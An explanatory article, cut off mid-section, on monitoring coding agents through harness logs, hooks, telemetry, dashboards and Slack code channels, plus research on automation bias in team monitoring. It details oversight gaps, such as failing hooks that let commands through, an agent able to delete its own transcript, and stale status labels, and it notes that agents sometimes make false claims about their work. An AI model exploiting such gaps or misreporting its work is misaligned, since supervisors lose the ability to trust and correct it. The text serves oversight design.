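# Monitoring autonomous coding agents through logs, dashboards and chat channels

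## What does a coding agent do, and what is there for a person to monitor?

A coding agent is a language model that plans and carries out programming work by calling tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A coding agent changes a project directly, while an ordinary chat assistant returns text that a programmer must copy into the project by hand. The agent sometimes works for hours with little human input. A human supervisor sets the goal, is responsible for the result, and follows the work through session logs, status dashboards, approval requests and shared chat channels.

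### The loop, the harness and the session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's agent. A person types an instruction. Software around the model combines it with standing rules, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model as one text, the prompt. The model produces either a message for the person or a tool call, which is a request to perform one action, such as running a command. For a tool call, the software performs the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

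The model only generates output. It acts on files and computers through the surrounding software, called the harness, which runs the tool calls, enforces permissions and records what happened. Monitoring depends on the harness because it can display, store or refuse any request that passes through it. But one tool call may start a script that makes a hundred changes, and the harness may capture only the command and whatever text the script prints.

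In an example from *How Claude Code works*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Tasks can be much longer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which runs from a person's message to the agent's closing reply. A session is the agent's continuous run on a task, from the first instruction to the end, and contains one or more turns. The harness stores the session's events in a log.

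The prompt grows with every step, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a warning given in the first ten minutes is still in the prompt two hours later.

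The agent ends its turn with a message, but Bolin points out that the primary output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. Programmers inspect such changes with tools that are much older than agents. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. A pull request packages a proposed change for review before it enters the shared version of the project. Automated tests are small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with an expected result.

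These tools are less useful when an agent writes the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions, so a reviewer has more to read. They also argue that tests stop being independent evidence when the same agent writes both the tests and the code. The reviewer must then check whether the tests capture what the user wanted, which shifts the checking to the tests but doesn't reduce it.

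### Interactive and unattended sessions

Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes agentic coding as work that the software does "while you watch, redirect, or step away". Whether the person steps away makes a great difference to monitoring.

During an interactive session, a person is present and can answer the agent's questions or interrupt it. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the usual cycle, in which someone asks for a change such as a "like" button, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the work, and the person checks it and writes the next prompt. To interrupt Claude Code while it is working, the person can press Escape, which cancels the running tool call at once, or type a correction, which the model reads when the current tool calls finish.

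An unattended session runs while nobody is following it. A developer may start one deliberately, for instance as a cloud session that continues after the laptop is closed, or may walk away from a terminal while the agent is working. The agent runs the same loop whether or not someone is watching, and a session can switch between attended and unattended partway through. Anthropic treats a check that the agent can run itself, such as a test suite, as a prerequisite for unattended runs. It warns in its glossary that without one, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

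In both settings, a supervisor may want to know what the agent did, what it found, what state the work is in and whether a decision is needed. Someone who has followed a session already knows most of what was done and wants to know whether the present direction is right. A finding, such as the bug being in a different module from the one everybody suspected, can change the plan immediately, and the supervisor can answer a question from the agent in a few seconds. Someone who comes back in the morning has to reconstruct everything, including whether the agent finished or stopped at one o'clock with a question, and whether and how it went around any obstacle. They can learn only the state of the work from the word "finished" on a dashboard.

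### Supervisory control before coding agents

Engineers faced the problem of overseeing largely self-running machines decades ago, with aircraft, power plants and industrial robots. They call the human operator's role supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, explains the name by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and summarize what happened for the manager.

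Thomas Sheridan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer who chaired the workshop, divided the supervisor's work into five stages. Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. Teaching ("instruct" in the workshop report) means turning that plan into commands the machine can execute. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making minor adjustments as it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control loop, either to stop one task and start another or to take emergency action by hand. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan.

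The stages form loops that run at different speeds. Adjustments within monitoring happen at short intervals, the return from intervening to instructing takes longer, and the return from learning to planning takes longest. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) also lists discovering that the machine has failed or completed its task as a separate item between monitoring and intervening. That discovery is a large part of the job for someone with an agent running in another window.

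Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of all events at once, and might be unable to weigh them all even with full access. The ideal system would therefore give the supervisor only the information appropriate to a particular decision, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. These requirements still suit an agent dashboard fairly well.

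### Seven stages for supervising coding agents

A coding agent works out much of its own method, whereas an autopilot executes goals that a person has specified, so the old stages may no longer fit. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They recruited 20 developers who used coding agents regularly and had at least three years of professional or graduate research experience. They analysed 19, because one could not use their normal set-up. Each participant worked on a task from an ongoing project for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud on a video call, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers derived a draft framework from the first eight sessions and tested it against each of the other eleven, removing one stage and adding one loop.

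The result has seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Counterpart in the five-stage account | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | Plan, together with the initial teaching | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Monitor | Review, or a new Plan after stopping the run |
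| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | No separate stage | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Inspects the completed work by reading diffs, running tests or trying the feature | Part of Monitor | Teach, Manual Fix or the next task |
| Teach | Prompts the agent to correct a problem | Teach, after an intervention | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code directly | Intervene, by taking direct control | Review |
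| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in instruction files and documentation for later tasks | Learn | The next Plan |

Teaching at the outset becomes part of planning because the agent can act on a plan written in plain language. The changes in the middle of the table matter more for monitoring. Park and colleagues found that developers treat inspecting finished work as a separate stage, and that most correction starts there. Developers still intervene in the older sense, by interrupting a run, but mainly to stop an agent that has gone fundamentally wrong and plan again.

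The developers in this study also drew waiting into their diagrams as a normal part of the workflow. One participant used the time to plan and instruct further work, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described the supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, so gaps in attention are not new.

To look beyond the 19, Park and colleagues applied the framework to three developer forums on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from May to August 2026 and removed those with deleted content, no comments or an off-topic label. A language model screened the remaining 11,471, and the researchers analysed a final set of 102 threads with 12,912 comments. They marked 1,114 relevant passages in an initial sample of 30 threads, of which 366 concerned Review, 74 Wait and 73 Monitor. These figures don't measure how closely people watch their agents, because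 they count what people chose to write about in threads selected for being rich in such passages.

Park and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the framework. The tasks lasted 40 minutes, so the study cannot show how people supervise a run that lasts all night or a project that spans many sessions. Participants also saw Sheridan's five stages before they drew their own, so some of the resemblance between the two accounts may come from the study's design. This makes the differences more believable, because participants who separated Review from Monitor, or gave Wait its own box, were departing from the example they had been shown. Park and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether any of these ways of supervising produces better software.

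### Correcting, preventing and reconstructing

People monitor agents for different purposes, and a display that is good for one can be nearly useless for another.

To correct an agent's work, a supervisor has to find out whether the result is what they wanted. It helps to compare the diff, the test results and the running feature with the original request. Catching a mistake early saves effort, but the supervisor can often still correct it later. Claude Code, for example, copies a file's contents before editing it and can restore them.

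A person trying to prevent harm has much less time to act. According to Anthropic, those saved copies cover only file changes, not actions that affect remote systems such as databases and deployments. Rewinding also does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. A display meant to prevent harm therefore has to show the proposed action and what it would affect before the action runs.

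To establish afterwards what happened, an investigator needs a complete, chronological record that outlasts the session. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted systems to keep their operating history so that operators could ask "what happened when". They also advised showing a supervisor no more than the decision requires, which is hard to reconcile with an investigator's needs because an investigator cannot know in advance which details will matter. The obvious solution is to keep a full log and show the supervisor a selective view of it.

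### Seeing an action and being able to stop it

If an agent issues a command that deletes a table from a live database, a dashboard that shows commands the moment they run can work as designed and still show this one too late for anyone to prevent the deletion.

Wang and colleagues formalise this distinction as one between verifiability and steerability. Verifiability is the expected agreement between a person's judgement of the agent's output and the correct judgement. Steerability is how closely the agent's behaviour after a person intervenes matches what the intervention was meant to achieve. A supervisor can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Wang and colleagues particularly object to systems that carry out a whole plan and only then let the user accept or reject it.

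Passive monitoring means observing or recording an agent's work without making any action wait for a check to pass. A log is passive, and so is a live view with a stop key, because actions go ahead unless somebody presses the key in time. A permission prompt is not passive, because it holds an action until a person approves it. An automated reviewer that can block actions is not passive either. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Anthropic has made this the default mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. A person watching such a session may be monitoring passively while the classifier controls what runs.

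A supervisor has to know which actions each safeguard covers. Where a project requires approval of pull requests, the agent's code cannot enter the shared version until a reviewer agrees, but the approval comes too late to stop any command the agent ran while preparing the change. Technical limits have similar gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

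A stop key may be enough to catch a slow or obviously mistaken command while the supervisor is at the screen. Once the supervisor leaves, no one is there to press it, and a permission prompt holds up the work until someone returns, unless a rule or an automated reviewer approves or rejects the request.

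## How do an agent's actions become a log or a dashboard?

Suppose a developer, Priya, asks a coding agent to fix a login page and publish the fix. The agent has edited two files and saved the changes as a commit, a recorded set of changes in the version-control program Git. It now has to push the commit, or send it to the shared repository on a server. The push takes a few seconds, and most of what a supervisor can later learn about it depends on what the harness records during that time.

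### The path of one push

The model first generates a tool call, which contains the name of the shell tool, the command `git push origin fix-login` and settings such as a time limit. In Claude Code, the harness then passes the call to any matching hooks, which are scripts or other checks that it runs at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a script that searches commands for `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and blocks the call if it finds that text. If the script finds nothing, it returns no decision and the call goes on to the normal permission check.

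That check compares the call with stored rules and the session's permission mode. The harness may then run the command, refuse it, or hold it until a person or an automated reviewer decides. Codex adds a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, so a push from inside the sandbox would fail without permission to reach the server.

Once the call has permission, the harness runs the command as an ordinary process and waits for it to end. It collects the process's printed output and its exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. The harness returns this result to the model and writes it to the session's log. Claude Code also runs a second set of hooks at this point. A dashboard that follows the session can then display the output and update the status.

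A refused tool call leaves fewer records than one that runs. Claude Code can export one event for the permission decision and another for the result, but it produces the result event only if the tool ran. An investigator who searches only the result events would miss a push that the agent attempted and Priya refused.

### A sample record

The record below is invented. It brings together facts that real products spread over several events and files.

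| Field | Sample value | What a supervisor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-06 21:14:09 UTC | When the push ran, and what happened just before and after it |
| Session | 7f3a | Which run of the agent made the push, and so which instructions the agent had |
| Requester | priya@example.com | Whose task the agent was working on |
| Command | `git push origin fix-login` | That the agent pushed to a separate branch called "fix-login" and not to the main version |
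| Working directory | /home/priya/shop | Which copy of which project the agent was using |
| Exit code | 0 | That Git reported success |
| Files changed | login.py, test_login.py | Whether the pushed commit stayed within the task |
| Approver | priya@example.com, once | Who allowed the push, and that the permission did not extend to later ones |

Priya both requested and approved this push, so nothing in the record suggests that a second person looked at it.

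An exit code of zero does not prove that an agent's tests passed. If the agent pipes the test output into a second program that saves it to a file, many shells return only the second program's exit code, so the record can show a zero even though the tests failed. A supervisor has to read the output to know whether the tests passed.

The list of changed files takes the most work to produce. When the agent uses the harness's editing tool, the harness can identify the file directly. A shell command can change any number of files without naming them, so the harness has to compare the folder before and after the command, or query Git. Pushing doesn't change the local files, so for a push the useful list is the files in the commit.

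Real approver fields can be much vaguer than the sample. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's exported data, lists separate values for a one-time approval, an approval with "don't ask again", a refusal and a dismissed prompt. Decisions from hooks have their own value, `hook`, but other automatic decisions share `config`. These include decisions based on project settings, personal rules, company policy, the permission mode and inherently safe tools, and the event does not record which one applied. If Priya had chosen "don't ask again" for such pushes last month, tonight's push would appear as `config`, with no link to her choice. Claude Code also uses `config` when the permission request itself fails.

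### Getting events out of the harness

The simplest source is the transcript, a file that holds the conversation and the tool calls. Claude Code and Codex save transcripts on the developer's computer by default. These are convenient to read after a session but unreliable for other software to use. Claude Code writes the file with a slight delay, so the newest messages may be missing when a script opens it. Anthropic also treats the format as internal and warns that any release can break tools built on it. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's machines and keeps its session logs there. For Copilot sessions on a developer's own computer, Microsoft's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* explains that VS Code uploads a copy to the user's GitHub account by default, which stays private unless the user shares it.

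Hooks deliver events while the session is running. For each shell command, a Claude Code hook can receive the session identifier, the working directory, the permission mode and the command itself. The hook's script can copy these to a server, and if it runs before the command, it can also block the call. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but Anthropic classes other failure codes as non-blocking errors, including 1, which programs commonly return when they crash. A broken security check will therefore normally let the command through, with an error notice in the session. Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting that makes a hook's failure block the action.

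Notifications are meant for people who aren't watching the agent. Codex can start an external program, such as one that posts to a chat service, but only when the agent's turn ends. Its terminal interface can also notify the user of an approval request, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting that limits these notifications to when the terminal is not in focus. A notification may also require a particular window to be open. In Claude Code, the notification that a background session has finished or failed fires only while the session dashboard is open, according to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*.

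A company with hundreds of developers can't collect files from every laptop by hand. Claude Code and Codex can instead send data to a central server through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting measurements and event records from software. In both products, this export is off until someone configures it. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, such as cost or the number of tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure usage). Log events record individual occurrences, such as a prompt or a tool result. Traces connect the operations that belong to one request.

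An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records the start, end and details of one operation. Spans can contain other spans. In Claude Code, Priya's instruction opens an outer span, and every model request and tool call gets a span inside it. The span for the push contains two more, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. If the push took 200 seconds and 194 of them were spent waiting for permission, the delay came from an unanswered prompt and not from the network. When the agent starts a subagent, a helper that takes on part of the task, the subagent's spans sit inside the call that started it, so an investigator can tell which agent did what. Outside OpenTelemetry, "trace" usually means the readable view of an agent's steps and reasoning on a screen.

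None of these channels interprets the events. Claude Code exports them raw, and the receiving system has to detect unusual patterns and raise alerts.

### What dashboards show

Dashboards show a selection of this material. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes Claude Code's agent view as one screen for all background sessions. The screen groups sessions under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", and each row shows the session's name, its latest status or question, and a time. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents the screen as a replacement for juggling several terminal windows and keeping a mental list of what each one needs.

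GitHub offers a similar list on its website and, according to *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025), inside the editor. Opening a session shows its live log, token count and length. The log contains Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used, including test runs. It also contains the output from setting up the agent's working environment, which can show that a test failed for a reason unrelated to the code, such as a missing package. According to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026), the log shows only what each subagent is currently doing unless the supervisor expands it to see the full output.

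A supervisor can intervene from the same screen. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a box below the log for follow-up instructions, which Copilot acts on after its current tool call, and a button that stops the session. Stopping the session prevents further work but leaves on the server any commits the agent has already pushed, including faulty ones.

People can also view the file changes, usually as a diff, and a team may follow the whole task in a code channel, which is a Slack channel for that one task. Anthropic calls the costs that Claude Code exports approximations and refers users to their provider for billing. A sudden rise in cost is still worth an alert, because the agent may be using tokens to repeat a failed step.

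### How software computes a status

A dashboard derives a status such as "working" from events. A developer could build a basic status display with Claude Code's hooks. The status changes to "working" when the user submits a prompt and to "waiting for input" when the agent requests permission. It changes to "finished" when the model's response ends, or to "failed" when an error from the model provider ends the turn. The dashboard keeps showing the last status until another event changes it.

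A stalled agent can look like a working one because its status label doesn't change until a new event arrives or a time limit expires. If Git stops during a push to prompt for a password, the harness keeps waiting for the command to end, and the label stays at "working". The same thing can happen when the model provider is overloaded. By default, Claude Code repeats a failed request up to ten times and exports an error event only after it stops retrying, so the event log has no separate entries for the earlier attempts. If the laptop running the agent goes to sleep, there may be no closing event.

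Claude Code's agent view also shows whether a session's process is still running. This reveals a crash, but not a process that is waiting for a password. The time since the last event is more informative, but a dashboard designer has to choose a threshold. Five minutes without an event would be alarming during a push but normal during a long test suite. For errors from the model provider, Anthropic recommends checking whether the same session later made a successful request, which means it recovered.

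A rule that looks only for recent activity will class an agent as healthy even if it runs the same failing test forty times, because each run produces new events. To detect that the agent is making no progress, the software has to compare events with one another, for example by counting identical commands or checking whether the diff has changed between test runs.

A "finished" status has a similar weakness, because an agent ends its turn with a closing message whether it has solved the problem or given up. The agent may explain in the message which happened, but agents sometimes make false claims about their own work, and a status based on a false claim will also be wrong.

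### What a log needs to serve as evidence

A progress display can be useful even if it leaves out a lot, but an investigation into who pushed a damaging change needs a more complete log, which the default settings often don't produce. By default, Claude Code's exported events include the length of each prompt but not its text, and they omit the commands the agent ran. From these events alone, an investigator could establish that Priya's agent ran a shell command at 21:14 and that it succeeded, but not that the command was a push. If an administrator turns on the details, Claude Code exports shell commands in full but shortens other long arguments. It removes the model's extended reasoning whatever the settings. Codex includes only a snippet of each tool's output.

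Even a log of every tool call can omit what happened inside a script, so a second, independent source helps. OpenAI compares Codex logs with alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors the computer itself and can detect actions that the harness never recorded. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the endpoint alert identifies a suspicious event, and the Codex log helps explain what the user and the agent were trying to do. An AI system examines the original request, the approvals and the tool results, then passes its analysis to the security team.

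The order of events can also be misleading. Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts with each new process, even within the same session. If Priya closes the program and resumes the session the next morning, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the number only to order events with the same timestamp. When records come from several computers, their clocks have to be synchronized.

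Products differ in how they record who made a change. Claude Code has no separate account for the agent, and its events attribute every command and edit to the developer who started the session. That makes the responsible person easy to find, but an investigator needs other evidence to distinguish what the developer typed from what the agent did under the developer's name. If a company uses Claude Code through a direct API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the only identifiers in the events are a random installation ID and a session ID, unless the company adds names itself. Copilot's cloud agent is the author of its own commits, and the person who assigned the task is listed as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit message contains a permanent link to the session log, so a reviewer who finds a strange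 line of code months later can look up why the agent wrote it.

The agent must not be able to alter the record. Priya's transcript is in her home directory, and the agent's commands run with her permissions. Unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents it, the agent could delete the file, perhaps by accident while clearing disk space. A copy on a server that the agent cannot modify is much safer, but it only protects events that have already arrived. Codex sends its events in batches, so a crash could lose the last few.

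The settings that control the export need the same protection. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the destination for a whole company, and the program then removes conflicting settings on a developer's machine. A developer can still switch off the stream of events unless the administrator also fixes the setting that selects the exporter. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, which is sensible because an agent may be able to edit files in its project.

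Records may also be gone before anyone investigates. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default. Codex lets users cap the size of its history file and drops the oldest entries once the file exceeds the cap. According to Microsoft's *Debugging agent work*, the debug log for agents in VS Code does not persist between editor sessions. By contrast, users can archive Copilot's cloud sessions but not delete them. If someone discovers in December that Priya's October push opened a security hole, Claude Code's default settings will already have deleted the local transcript, and the investigation will depend on whatever the company exported.

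Keeping everything for longer is also risky, because commands can contain passwords and access keys, and files the agent reads may contain customer data. Anthropic warns that detailed events may include sensitive values and advises companies to filter them in the receiving system. A good filter replaces the secret with a marker and keeps the rest of the command, so an investigator can still see what ran. The filter also has to run before people can open the log. By default, anyone with access to a repository can view its Copilot cloud sessions, including any keys in the logs.

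### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by interpreting its output correctly, overriding it and stopping it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Coding agents usually fall outside these articles because general software development is not among the high-risk uses that the Act lists. However, the list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers, so an employer who had an AI system judge developers' performance from their session logs could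 come under the rules. The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so a company whose use of it qualified as high-risk would need to keep them longer if they were its only logs.

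## What changes when an agent works in a shared chat channel?

Priya's transcript is on her laptop, where her colleagues can't read it. In a shared chat channel, they can follow the agent's work as it happens and reply to it. Engineers who run servers were already working this way in the early 2010s and called it ChatOps.

### ChatOps

ChatOps means running technical operations by typing commands to a bot in a group chat room. *Meet Hubot*, an introduction to GitHub's bot, credits the term to Jesse Newland, a principal engineer at the company. According to GitHub's *Say Hello to Hubot*, the bot shipped GitHub's code and was the interface to its continuous integration server, which builds and tests each change.

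*ChatOps at GitHub* (Newland, 2013) describes an upgrade of Git on the company's file servers. An engineer put the new version number on a branch and told Hubot to try the change on one server without applying it. Hubot posted the installed version and the one that would replace it. The engineer then applied the change to that server, asked Hubot for a graph of the server's load, merged the pull request and upgraded the other file servers. Everyone in the chat room could read the commands and the results.

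Newland listed questions he no longer had to ask, such as whether a deployment had finished and whether anybody was responding to an alert. He also quoted a colleague whose main motivation for Hubot was "teaching by doing by making things visible". New staff learned the commands by watching others use them, and colleagues could point out mistyped commands. DevOpsDays' *ChatOps*, the abstract of a workshop by a GitHub engineer, adds that nobody has to retype into a chat channel what they have just done elsewhere.

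Hubot ran scripts that people had written in advance, so the command in the chat room was a fairly complete account of what would happen. A coding agent chooses its own commands and runs them outside the chat, so colleagues in the channel see only what it posts there.

### From threads to code channels

Anthropic connected Claude Code to Slack in December 2025. When a user mentions @Claude in a channel or thread, Claude checks whether the message is a coding task and, if it is, starts a new session. According to ITPro's *Claude Code is coming to Slack*, Claude feeds recent messages from the channel and thread into the session and uses them to choose among the user's connected repositories. It posts progress updates in the thread while it works. Techzine's *Anthropic integrates Claude Code with Slack* reports that it finishes with a link to the full session and an option to open a pull request.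 People in the channel can therefore follow its progress in the thread, but they have to open the link to see the details.

Other agents were arriving in Slack at the same time. In *The Rise of Software Engineering Agents in Slack*, Justice (2025) listed Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot alongside Claude Code and described the result as "multiplayer" coding.

Slack's own engineers found that threads worked poorly for long tasks. Steigman and Bowman (2026) write in *Slack Code*, the launch post of 20 August, that an agent's many steps made a thread "cramped and noisy", while private browser tabs hid the work from the team. Slack therefore introduced code channels, each holding one agent task. At first, they worked with a few partners' agents, including Claude, Copilot and Cognition's Devin. A week after the launch, Hernandez (2026) wrote in *Slack Code* that the programming interface was still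 a beta for selected partners. Slack opened it to all developers in November 2026, so companies can now connect agents they built themselves.

### Inside a code channel

A code channel is an ordinary Slack channel with extra properties. According to Slack's technical description, these mark it as an agent channel, record the session (which agent is assigned, its state and who started it) and hold the working context that the agent publishes. Slack used channels instead of creating a new type of conversation because companies' existing controls, such as retention rules and legal holds, already work on them.

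Suppose a colleague reports the login bug in the team's usual channel. Priya mentions the agent there and describes the problem, and the agent opens a code channel for the task. She could also have opened it herself with a button, from a direct message with the agent, or through an automated workflow. The new channel is public or private to match the original conversation, unless Priya or the agent chooses otherwise. According to Slack's help page, anyone can join a public code channel, while members of the original conversation can join a private one. Members can add more people and agents.

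| Part of the channel | Who can write it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Any member, and the agent | Requests, replies and progress updates |
| Session status | The assigned agent's bot | Whether the agent is working, waiting for someone or done |
| Context bar | The assigned agent's bot | Links to material such as the repository, branch and pull request |
| Tabs | The assigned agent's bot publishes them | Diffs, web previews, interactive views and longer documents |
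| Comments on a diff | Any member | Remarks on particular lines, sent to the channel as a message |
| Closing summary | The assigned agent's bot | The agent's account of the finished task |

Priya can't correct the context bar if it names the wrong branch, but she can post a message about it or press the stop button, which pauses the agent's response so she can enter a new prompt. In the sidebar, Slack labels a session "Needs attention" if the agent is blocked, and "Inactive" if neither the agent nor the members have done anything for a set time. The labels for working, waiting and done come from the agent, so they are only as reliable as its account of its progress.

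When the work is done, the agent can archive the channel and attach a summary, with a link to the message where the task began. People can archive it too. A channel that nobody archives leaves the sidebar after seven idle days. Archived channels stay searchable, but members can't send messages or prompts unless someone reopens the channel.

The agent also chooses which working context to publish. If it runs forty commands and posts one diff, the team sees only the diff. Steigman and Bowman compare an archived code channel to an audit log, but Slack's audit records cover only the channel's creation, archiving and membership changes. There is no separate entry when an agent posts a diff or rewrites the context bar, although the result is visible in the channel. An investigator who wants to know what the agent ran still needs the harness's log. The channel's content may also be incomplete by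 the time of the investigation, because messages and files follow separate retention policies. A company could delete the discussion of a change while keeping the diff, or the reverse.

### The case for working in the open

Steigman and Bowman argue that an agent in a private tab gives one person "more of the same thinking". The rest of the team finds out about the work afterwards, when it is too late to question an assumption or supply a fact that only they knew. In a code channel, they can do both while the agent is still working.

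Slack's announcement of the open interface illustrates this with a production alert at two in the morning. An agent opens a code channel, collects the relevant logs and starts on a fix. The on-call engineer wakes up, reads along and notices that the agent is looking at the wrong service. The engineer redirects it, a teammate who knows the right service adds missing context, and the team lead finds a proposed fix and a record of how the team arrived at it. The example is invented but plausible. The correction depends on the engineer reading the channel at the right moment and on the agent having posted enough to show which service it is examining.

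Hernandez stresses that more kinds of people can take part. A designer can comment on a preview and a product manager can pass on what a customer said, even if neither has access to the development environment. Colleagues with the necessary credentials handle the actions that require them. A person who joins late can read what has happened so far instead of explaining everything to the agent again in a new conversation.

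To support its case, Slack reports that GitHub Copilot opens a code channel in 30% of its agent sessions, that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day, and that more than 150 customers and partners asked for access to the interface before its general release. These figures show interest and active use, but they don't measure how many channels had a second person in them, whether that person read the diff, or how many errors anyone caught. A channel that closes within a day may hold a small task that went well or a change that nobody examined for long. TechRepublic's *Slack Code* likewise points out that visible coding doesn't automatically produce good software.

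### Do more watchers catch more errors?

A person in a shared channel who knows that somebody else is watching may watch less, so adding colleagues may not reduce missed problems as much as adding independent backups would. Engineers add backup components to a machine because independent failures rarely coincide. If each component fails one time in ten, two independent ones fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

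*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information. It leads people to miss problems that the aid doesn't report (omission errors) and to follow the aid even when other information contradicts it (commission errors).

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Each crew completed four simulated flights, tracking a moving target, reporting when the aircraft passed certain points and responding to gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Both members of a pair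 were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do.

On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six each. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained automation bias and its two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. The omission result matters for code channels because an agent that has overlooked a problem will not post about it.

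The experiment couldn't establish why the second person added nothing because, as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, nobody had measured how much each person monitored. In 2016 they measured this with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data in 144 trials. Some participants worked alone, and others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same system.

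Participants who worked alone made full checks in about 112 of the 144 trials, while those with a partner did so in about 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125 trials, not significantly more than one person working alone. They would have covered roughly 137 if each had checked independently and as often as the solo participants. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the results show how often people checked, not how many faults they missed.

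*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that also measured how many automation failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams then had an advantage. Psychologists call the drop in effort social loafing, and these results suggest that teams can prevent it by making each person's contribution visible.

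A colleague may also notice a problem and say nothing. People feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which a member of the group appeared to have a seizure. When participants believed they were alone with the victim, 85% helped before the seizure ended. Each person was slower and less likely to respond when there were more bystanders. In a busy code channel, several people might see the agent editing the wrong file and each assume that someone else has already told it.

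None of these experiments involved a coding agent. Both members of a pair had the same instruments and training, and Cymek and colleagues also told their participants not to talk. But Slack's argument depends on teammates who know different things and can discuss them. Someone who maintains the payment system may recognise a mistake that Priya would miss however carefully she looked. The laboratory results are strong evidence against relying on the number of people watching, but they are much less informative about inviting a particular expert.

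No published experiment appears to test whether having more people in an agent's channel catches more of the agent's errors. *SlackBench* (2026) uses Slack conversations from people and coding agents working on real research projects, but it scores the agents on tasks such as searching and summarising. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) puts two people and an AI agent in a shared code editor to study learning. A direct test would plant known errors in an agent's work, vary the number and expertise of the people in its channel, and count how many errors they report before the change is merged.

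### One named owner

The best field evidence on shared responsibility for code comes from Meta. Its developers can ask a whole team to review a change, and each member may then leave it to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment with 12,500 developers. For half of them, changes assigned only to a team went to that team as usual. For the other half, software also assigned each such change to one person, picked at random from the three most suitable reviewers.

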